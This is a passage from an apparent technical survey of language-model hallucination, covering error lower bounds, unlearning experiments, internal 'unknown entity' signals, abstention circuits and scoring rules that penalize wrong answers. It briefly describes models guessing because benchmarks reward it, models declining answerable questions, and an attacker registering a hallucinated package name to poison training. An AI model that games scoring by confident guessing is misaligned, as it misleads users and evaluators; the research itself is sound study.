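2. The share of valid text that the judge rejects is $1 - p(A)$, which is at most $1 - \hat{p}(A) + \delta$. The quantity $1 - \hat{p}(A)$ is the model's total probability for everything it rejects. That covers the remaining false statements and at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid ones, each with a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less.
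3. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so the two shares add up to $2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$. The matching probabilities add up to at most $\text{err} + |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| + \delta$.

Suppose, for example, that someone's birthday never came up in training, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. That is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is 1/2. Since the judge accepts nothing, $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 363/364. The model's actual chance of naming a wrong date is 364/365, so the bound is almost exact.

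If the model answered "I don't know" instead, it would make no error, and the inequality would still hold because $\delta$ would be large. The model would put all its probability on a reply that rarely appears in text about birthdays, which mostly gives dates.

Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model gives its accepted statements more total probability than the text does, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor lowers the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so it should be close to zero once training has found the best scale. Measurements often find that pretrained models are well calibrated, including GPT-4 before reinforcement learning. A pretrained model that always abstained on unknown birthdays would therefore have to depart from the text it learned to imitate.

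#### Facts that appear only once

The inequality gives a forecast only if we know how many questions the model has no answer to. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the entries in a large sample appear only once, the chance that the next entry is new is also about 20%. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once therefore indicates how often a question will be about a fact missing from the training data.

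Most of the predicted errors concern facts the model never saw, not facts it saw only once, which it may well have memorized.

For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem in the 2025 paper states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share whose fact appears once, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays $m$ is 364, and $2/m$ is about 0.005. With $s$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the bound depends on $N$ as follows.

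| Birthday examples in training | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The rule of thumb that the error rate is at least 20% when 20% of facts appear once is therefore accurate only for very large samples. For small samples, the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can get close to the minimum. With 100 million examples, its error rate need not exceed about 20.1%.

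Deleting every fact that appears once would make the model do worse, even though the formula for the minimum would then give $s = 0$. Users would still ask about the same people, and the model would get fewer of their birthdays right. The formula would also no longer apply, because it holds only if the training examples are a fair sample of the questions.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text can lower $s$, because the theorem counts each one as an example but never as a fact that appears once. A model that merely copied how often the text abstains would also abstain on some facts it knew. Even so, the formula fits the distinction between forgetting and new learning well, because adding examples of abstention reduces the predicted errors and removing text does not.

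#### What the argument assumes

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, meaning that the right answer to one question gives no clue to any other. Birthdays are close to arbitrary, but many facts can be partly predicted from others. For example, a person's name may suggest their native language, so a guess about it will often be right.

The theorem also assumes that there is one way to state each fact, that the training text contains no errors, and that users' questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues admit that the last assumption is unrealistic. They expect real error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail, so the theorem still gives a useful minimum.

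The assumption of a small $\delta$ matters more, because later training can make $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They think models keep guessing after pretraining largely because tests give no credit for abstaining. The theorem shows that error-free data and good pretraining will not produce the habit of abstaining, so a chatbot that has this habit must have acquired it some other way. It does not establish how a finished chatbot will behave.

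### An early attempt to unlearn hallucinations

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) seems to be the first paper to use unlearning directly against a language model's hallucinations. Its introduction describes hallucinations as wrong facts that a model learned from its training data. Its experiment is broader, since it uses HaluEval, a collection of questions with wrong answers that the model may not have seen in training.

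The method combines three goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \epsilon_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \epsilon_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}$$

The first term is gradient ascent on the wrong answers. The second trains the model to reply to the same questions with unrelated answers taken at random from elsewhere. The third keeps its predictions on ordinary questions close to those of the original model. The coefficients $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ weight the three terms, and the simplest version leaves out the second term.

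Yao and colleagues also used the method against harmful answers and copyrighted text. For the copyright test, they first trained the models on a Harry Potter novel, then prompted them with the beginnings of passages from it. They counted a continuation as a leak if its wording overlapped with the book's by more than a fairly low threshold. The table gives the results of the simplest version of the method for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in a reply.

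| Target | Failure rate on trained prompts | Failure rate on unseen prompts | Diversity on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 54% → 2% | 51.5% → 1% | 0.358 → 0.955 |
| Copyrighted text | 81% → 0% | 81% → 0% | 0.683 → 0.007 |
| Hallucinations | 49.5% → 13% | 45.5% → 8.5% | 0.473 → 0.012 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on other text barely changed the hallucination rate, so the drop to 8.5% on unseen questions looks impressive. But a diversity of 0.012 means that only about one token in 80 was new. On the trained questions diversity fell from 0.435 to 0.035. Yao and colleagues did not score the fluency of these replies, because they consider such a score meaningless when more than 80% of the text repeats a single character. Including the random answers did not help. The hallucination rate on unseen questions stayed at 8.5% and diversity fell further, to 0.005. (The high diversity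 for harmful answers is no sign of quality either, since the output there was mostly blank space or nonsense.)

The long training probably contributed to this. In a trial on harmful answers, the loss was already very high after about 200 batches of examples, but the model kept giving harmful replies until after about 1,000. Yao and colleagues concluded that training has to continue well after the loss looks high enough.

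#### Why the low error rate does not mean honest answers

The scoring rule compared each reply with a known wrong answer and a known right one. A reply counted as a hallucination if it was at least 10% more similar to the wrong answer. Correct answers, "I don't know" and rows of repeated characters are usually not counted. A new false answer could also be missed if it did not resemble the recorded one. The remaining 8.5% may not be hallucinations, because a meaningless string can be slightly closer to the wrong answer by chance.

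*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* makes the related criticism that most hallucination tests check only whether a reply is correct, so they treat a confident error and a suitably cautious one alike. A fair test of unlearning would need at least four categories: right, wrong, abstained and unintelligible.

The model also seems to have learned to recognize a type of question rather than the limits of its own knowledge. Yao and colleagues say this too, noting that the HaluEval questions are deliberately misleading while the ordinary ones are straightforward, so the model only has to tell the two collections apart. It still answered the ordinary questions much as before. More than half of the unseen HaluEval questions had not led to a hallucination before unlearning, and the original model presumably answered some of those correctly. Because diversity was so low across the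 whole set, most of these correct answers must have disappeared along with the hallucinations.

The ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA, which measures how often models repeat human falsehoods. Training that keeps predictions steady on those questions may well preserve any falsehoods the model already repeated.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the output is poor. They argue that nonsense is the best one can expect from training that contains only bad examples, and that one harmful answer can lose more trust than many good answers gain. Bad examples are also easy to collect. In their test on harmful answers with a smaller model, unlearning took about 2% as much computing time as standard training from human feedback. Their argument is good where giving no answer counts as success, as it does for copyrighted text and largely for harmful requests, but it is weaker for hallucinations.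 A blank reply misleads nobody, but the user can't learn from it that the model lacks the answer, and it doesn't help someone who asked a question the model could have answered.

#### Adding a better reply

In the experiment on harmful answers, Yao and colleagues made the output readable by replacing the random answers with the sentence "I can't assist it." A model with 1.3 billion parameters then gave harmful answers to 3% of unseen prompts, the same as with gradient ascent alone, while the diversity of its output rose from 0.101 to 0.816. They also suggest a filter that detects nonsense and replaces it with a fixed reply, which would require no further training.

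Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, train with a positive goal from the start. An evaluation model picks out the bad answers. Training pushes the new model away from those answers and pulls the numerical representation of its output toward the average for many normal answers. One of their examples asks which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles. The original model credits one of them with 11. After unlearning, it should reply that it does not have enough information.

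A user would want that reply from a model that doesn't know the answer. But training the model away from "11 titles" doesn't explain why it would admit ignorance instead, so the training toward normal answers must be mostly responsible. A fixed refusal and an average of good answers both give the model something new to learn.

### Where unlearning has worked better

Two later projects took on much narrower targets, and both kept the model's output usable.

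#### Invented package names

Spracklen and colleagues cut the share of invented package names by 88% on their smaller model and 78% on their larger one. Their method trains on individual tokens within a reply. It penalizes the tokens of an invented name, using a penalty based on negative preference optimization (NPO), and makes the tokens of a real name more likely through ordinary training. A third signal holds all other tokens near their original probabilities. Without that signal, the model became much worse at programming and sometimes did not stop generating text.

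Training also has to keep finding new errors. The model writes code, a program labels the replies by looking up every package name in a registry, and the model is trained on the labeled replies. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process repeats. The rate of invented names stayed above 10% without rewording, but fell to 3.9% after six rounds of it.

One comparison method is more informative about forgetting because it applied plain gradient ascent to the invented names and reinforced nothing. The programming figures are average scores on four coding tests.

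| Model | Invented names before | After gradient ascent | Programming before | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 7.2% | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 13.8% | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Suppression alone removed half to two thirds of the invented names without measurably harming programming ability. This is the best evidence so far that forgetting can reduce hallucinations without making a model useless. It may have worked partly because the penalty applied to a few tokens in each reply, whereas Yao and colleagues penalized whole answers. It probably also helped that the models already knew many real packages that could replace the invented ones.

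The full method reinforces real package names as well as suppressing invented ones. For one prompt about web servers, the model at first favored two invented names, "wsgi" and "asgi". During training, the probabilities of both fell toward zero, while those of the real packages "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" rose from almost nothing to near certainty. The model had produced these real names itself, but a registry had to confirm that they existed and training had to reinforce them.

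These results come from a narrow set of tasks. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts, which they chose because the models made many errors on them, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same tasks. The test therefore shows that the effect survives a change of wording, but not how the models would do on unrelated programming tasks.

Reinforcement also carries a risk that pure suppression does not. If an attacker registers a name the model invented, training treats the name as real and makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues warn that the process would not reveal this, and advise developers to use a registry snapshot checked for such names. They limit their method to fields where a program can look up the truth, such as package registries and bibliographies, and exclude open-ended factual claims.

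#### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that describe images sometimes mention things that are not there. *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a caption that says an airliner's landing gear is lowered when the picture shows no landing gear.

Training requires examples of real and invented objects. CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, makes it possible to find them without labeling by hand. In a check of 200 captions, fewer than 2% of objects scoring above 32 were invented, and fewer than 3% of those scoring below 23 were real. Training uses only objects with clearly high or low scores.

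The method lowers the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ is gradient ascent on the part of a sentence that mentions an invented object, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ is ordinary training on parts that mention real objects, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}$ is ordinary training on whole captions that match their images well. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights. Xing and colleagues tested the method on four models. By human judgment, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 42% to 24% for one of them, LLaVA, and from 31% to 14% for another, ShareGPT4V.

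They also tried parts of the method separately on a third model, MiniGPT4.

| Training | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Whole good captions only | 58% |
| Good and bad examples, applied to whole responses | 56% |
| Good and bad examples, applied to parts of sentences | 39% |
| Full method | 45% |

The version with 39% had the fewest invented objects, but it often wrote in fragments that people found hard to read. Training on whole captions fixed this but led to a few more errors. Training on good captions alone, with no forgetting, lowered the rate from 69% to 58%. Xing and colleagues do not report a version that used only the negative examples, because earlier work had found that this destroys a model's ability to write coherent sentences. So their results cannot show how much suppression would achieve by itself.

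Invented objects are still a good target for forgetting. If the model drops the invented landing gear from its caption, the caption is correct, and the user does not need to know that the model was unsure. The evidence is also in the image the model was given. In both respects, the error is more like a lapse than a guess about someone's birthday.

### Suppression with and without a replacement

All of these methods are called "unlearning", but only some have training goals that also teach the model what to produce on the inputs where it used to fail.

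| Method | Made less likely | Made more likely on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, gradient ascent | Known wrong answers | Nothing |
| Yao and colleagues, with random answers | Known wrong answers | Unrelated answers |
| Yao and colleagues, fixed reply (harmful prompts only) | Harmful answers | A refusal |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Answers marked as bad | Text similar to normal answers |
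| Spracklen and colleagues, gradient ascent | Invented package names | Nothing |
| Spracklen and colleagues, full method | Invented package names | Real package names |
| Xing and colleagues | Mentions of absent objects | Mentions of visible objects and whole good captions |

Only two of these methods use forgetting alone. Gradient ascent on whole wrong answers left a model that mostly repeated a single character, while gradient ascent on package names left a working programming assistant with far fewer errors. Hallucinations as a group therefore can't be classed as either forgettable or unforgettable.

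The success of gradient ascent suggests that many invented package names, which had seemed to be partly learned content and partly a missing disposition, are lapses in which the model knows a suitable package but names another. Forgetting works fairly well on lapses. The names that remained after gradient ascent (7% on one model and 14% on the other) may include more cases in which the model knew no suitable package. The data do not distinguish these cases from lapses, but adapting the method of Simhi and colleagues could, by checking whether a model ever names a real package for the same task.

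Even methods that add nothing to the model need outside labels to choose their targets. These labels require less knowledge than corrections, because a person can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

A developer could assemble such labels for the birthdays of a few thousand people and penalize every wrong date the model gives. If this changed only the answers about those people, the model would still guess everyone else's birthday. If the effect spread to all birthday questions, as it spread to unseen questions in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the model would stop giving Einstein's birthday too. To give Einstein's birthday but withhold Kalai's, the model would have to respond differently depending on whether it knows the date, and a list of wrong dates contains no examples of that difference.

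## Whether a model lacks a sense of its own ignorance or fails to act on it

A model that makes up a birthday may have no internal signal that it is guessing, or it may have one that it doesn't use (the "unused signal" described above). The difference determines how much a developer has to teach. If the signal exists, removing whatever overrides it might be enough to fix the failure.

### Models that judge their own answers

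*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that such a signal exists. The experiments used Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them only pretrained. In one test, a model answered a question and then judged whether its own answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and larger models separated the two better. The probabilities were well calibrated only when the prompt contained worked examples. Without examples, they mostly stayed close to 50%.

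The researchers also wanted to score a question before the model answered it, so they added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict what share of 30 attempts at a trivia question would be right.

To measure how well this score worked, they used AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick at random one question the model can answer and one it can't. AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score $s$, with ties counting as half:

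$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{known}}) > s(x_{\text{unknown}})\big)$$

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three known questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The known question scores higher in five of the six known-unknown pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83. Dividing every score by ten would not change the AUROC, although the scores would then be far too low as probabilities. AUROC therefore shows whether there is a usable signal, even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate as probabilities.

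The table gives the results for the largest model. The four tasks in the last column are the first four in the table.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over unevenly to other tasks, where its scores were often poorly calibrated. On story completion, they were low for almost every question. The scores did respond sensibly to new information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the score rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

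A high AUROC could also mean that the model had learned which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models pretrained on different text. Each gave an average score of about 0.47 to questions only it could answer and 0.41 to questions only the other could answer, so the score reflected a little self-knowledge. The training also adjusted the whole model, so it may have created part of the signal it was meant to reveal.

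### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal inside models that they had not trained to report it. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic.

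Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown names, whatever the type of name. For example, one feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men".

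These features came from the base model, the version that has gone through pretraining only, but they also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues changed the chat model's activations $x$ by adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Strengthening the "unknown" feature in this way made the smaller chat model decline almost every question about unknown names, where it had declined only some before. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model decline slightly less often, and it invented facts about a player who does not exist.

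They also removed the "unknown" direction from the model's weights. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the model's internal state, they computed

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

where $d$ is a row vector of length one. After this change, no component could write anything along that direction, and the model declined far fewer questions. In this case, removing something from the weights took away abstention that the model already had.

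The results suggest that pretraining produced a signal for unfamiliar names and that later training connected it to refusal. But the added vectors were about twice as large as the activations they changed, so the experiment shows that the signal can control abstention without showing how much it normally does. The effects were also weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

The connection was also incomplete. When asked whether they were sure they knew a given name, the models leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names. Another Gemma chat model answered questions despite having a modest signal of when it would be wrong. Among the questions it chose to answer, one feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. That feature is also active on text about undisclosed or undecided matters.

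### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a circuit that makes it say it lacks the information stays active unless something inhibits it. When a question mentions a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and inhibit the circuit, so the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin does not activate these features enough, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

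The default seems to come from later training. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball", as expected from pretraining on text where a sport usually follows such words.

If a model declines to answer by default, a developer might get it to decline more often just by weakening whatever switches that default off. This worked in one example, where the model had recognized the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he did not write. After the researchers strongly weakened the "known answer" features, it declined instead. But the model needs the same features to answer questions about Michael Jordan, and weakening them sometimes made it sound unsure which sport he played.

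The Karpathy error also shows the limits of a signal based on names. Anthropic explains that a model may recognize a name, switch off its default refusal, and then have nothing true to say. This may be what happens with an academic such as Kalai, whose name appears on many papers but whose birthday rarely appears anywhere. A model would need a signal that depends on the particular fact as well as the name, and the experiments on names do not show that it has one. (The evidence is also partial, since Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.)

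### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the competition between answering and abstaining in ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". Every other token counted as the start of an answer. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of abstaining tokens, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of answering tokens and $z_t(x)$ the logit of token $t$ after question $x$. The margin is

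$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. One model had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, so its strongest answering token was about 26 times as likely as its strongest abstaining token. Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin before the model wrote anything. In 97.6% of cases, its sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

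Half of the 3,000 questions were answerable. The others asked about unsolved problems or future events, asked for information that a supplied passage did not contain, or required a missing document.

Across the models and question sets, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. This means that when an answerable question was randomly paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about four times out of five. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models leaned toward answering them.

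The models leaned toward declining about 29% of the answerable questions, so they were not simply too eager to answer. One Qwen model answered only 11% of the unanswerable questions but declined 45% of the answerable ones, while a Ministral model answered 36% and declined 9%. Changing the threshold at which a model abstains would mostly reduce one of these errors by increasing the other.

#### Which components affect the margin

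A language model's internal state is a sum of contributions from attention heads, which move information between words, and feedforward blocks, which process each word separately. The margin is therefore approximately a sum as well:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

where $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of component $k$ and $\kappa(x)$ collects the remaining terms.

Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate component an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They labeled a component "commitment-promoting" (answer-promoting) if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. In the median model, the two groups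 together made up 5.2% of all components.

The components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a tendency to answer builds up first and that the later push toward abstention is often too weak to reverse it. In Anthropic's account, by contrast, the model declines by default. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, so both accounts could be right.

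The names of the two groups can mislead. A component tends to count as answer-promoting if it adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that lowers the margin by 0.5 on answerable questions and by 2.5 on unanswerable ones would therefore count as answer-promoting, even though it pushes toward abstention on both and pushes harder where abstention is right.

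#### Switching components off

The next table shows the effect of switching off each group. The percentages are of all 1,500 test questions, averaged over the ten models.

| Components switched off | Abstention became answer | Answer became abstention | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |

Switching off the answer-promoting components made the models answer more. Since the models had abstained on about half of the questions, roughly three in five abstentions turned into answers. Nguyen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and explain that these components help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The drop in AUROC supports that explanation, since switching off the same number of random components lowered it by only 0.069. The way the components were named also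 makes the result less surprising, because some of them may already have been promoting abstention.

The effect differed greatly between models. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters switched from abstaining to answering on 60% of all test questions and never switched the other way. The smaller Gemma model abstained more often overall, switching from answering to abstaining on 12.5% of questions and from abstaining to answering on 7.3%.

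#### Turning components up

The researchers also amplified each group to three times its normal strength. Half of the questions were answerable, so the overall error rate is the average of the other two columns.

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
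| Answer-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% |

Amplifying the components that promote abstention prevented a third of the false answers, but the models also declined more questions they should have answered, and the overall error rate hardly changed. Amplifying the components to a thousand times their normal strength did not help either, as the models still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions, not much less than at the start.

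#### Training a classifier to read the components

Nguyen and colleagues then left the circuit's components unchanged and trained a small neural network on labeled questions to predict whether the model should answer. The network's inputs were the components' contributions and a few summary figures.

Correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. The share of answerable questions that the model declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions it answered fell from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from declining fewer answerable questions, but both kinds of error became less common, which neither form of amplification achieved.

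This favors learning over switching parts off, because the useful information was spread over many components and the classifier had to learn from examples how to combine them. The combination could be simple, since a weighted sum of the same inputs gained 10.6 points. The choice of components also mattered. A network of the same kind that read the same number of components from outside the circuit was correct in 69.4% of its decisions, hardly better than the margin alone.

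Some of the gain may come from recognizing types of question, a problem that also affected the early attempt to unlearn hallucinations. On the collection of unsolved problems and future events, accuracy rose from 71% to 92%. On a separate collection of questions without a definite answer, which the classifier had not trained on, accuracy rose less, from 67% to 76%.

More seriously, the study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. This excludes the main example of a guess, Kalai's birthday, which has an answer even if a particular model doesn't know it. The abstaining tokens also cover only common ways of declining, and the margin describes a model's first token much better than a change of course later in the reply. The classifier overrides the model from outside, whereas training the model to abstain would change its disposition.

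### Neurons associated with hallucination

The strongest claim for removal comes from *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer is a hallucination. A neuron here is a single unit in a feedforward block. For each of six models, the researchers collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered wrongly in all ten. They then trained a classifier to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

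On new trivia questions, the classifiers detected hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also worked better than chance on the corresponding base models, which suggests that the neurons' role dates from pretraining. If so, undoing later training would not remove it.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, an intervention similar to those used to steer character traits. They measured over-compliance, their term for going along with a user even when that means sacrificing truth or safety. Their four tests covered questions with false premises (such as one about a cat's feathers), misleading information in the prompt, users who challenge a correct answer, and harmful requests. Suppressing the neurons generally made the models comply less, and amplifying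 them made the models comply more, though not always steadily.

This is some evidence that a developer can reduce a model's tendency to answer by removing something from it. But all four tests reward resistance, so a generally unhelpful model could also do well on them. Gao and colleagues say that simple suppression is not enough for effective control and that the hard part is keeping the model useful.

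#### The re-examination

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two related 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict hallucinations, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the model and the questions.

Switching off nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia only slightly, from 0.496 to 0.472. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with hallucination. The difference between normal operation and suppression was statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons affect the model's behavior. They did not check whether suppression damaged the model's general abilities.

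The method did not identify a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron. When several neurons rise and fall together, the classifier's penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. Under a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked near the top. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

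Deleting neurons could fail to remove a tendency to hallucinate if other neurons correlated with them carry the same signal. Cavus and colleagues did not test this by switching off whole groups of correlated neurons. They describe their results as refining the original claim, not refuting it.

The small drop in accuracy is compatible with the reduction in over-compliance because the two studies measured different outcomes. Gao and colleagues measured how often a model went along with something it should have resisted. Cavus and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly and counted refusals as wrong, so replacing a wrong guess with "I don't know" would not change the model's score. Neither measure shows whether suppressing these neurons makes a model abstain on trivia questions it would otherwise guess at.

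## Teaching calibration and abstention

A model that abstains well answers when it is likely to be right and otherwise responds "I don't know." Developers can train this behavior only by rewarding it, but the usual way of grading language models rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, guessing a random date on a birthday question earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

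Kalai and colleagues prove that on any test graded only as right or wrong, some answer always has a better expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes, because one of the plausible answers must be right. They also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

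Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so a method that makes a model abstain more can appear to make it worse. This plausibly explains why models still guess after later training. However, the argument shows only what the tests reward, not how much of a model's guessing they cause.

#### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and score answers as follows:

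$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if right} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

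The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. The next table applies it to the SimpleQA results described earlier for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained far more often.

| Points per 100 questions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty of 3 ($t = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

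The newer model does much better once errors are penalized, but a program that always abstained would beat it under either penalty. Only 46% of the answers it gave were right, and with a penalty of 1, more than 50% must be right to beat always abstaining. However, nobody had told either model about a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. The best amount of guessing depends on the penalty, so a model that isn't told the penalty cannot work out how sure it needs to be before answering. Stating it also lets researchers check whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises, without asking the model for its confidence as a percentage.

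### What a prompt can do

If models already had accurate estimates of their own reliability, stating the rule in the prompt might be enough. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* using PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they then made it give its best guess, which showed how many right answers it had withheld.

In their own prompt, they ask for a confidence level, list principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and state the scoring, which is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p$ is above 70%. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

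| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | Under 1% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 53% |
| Confidence, principles and payoffs | 56% | 36% | 19% |

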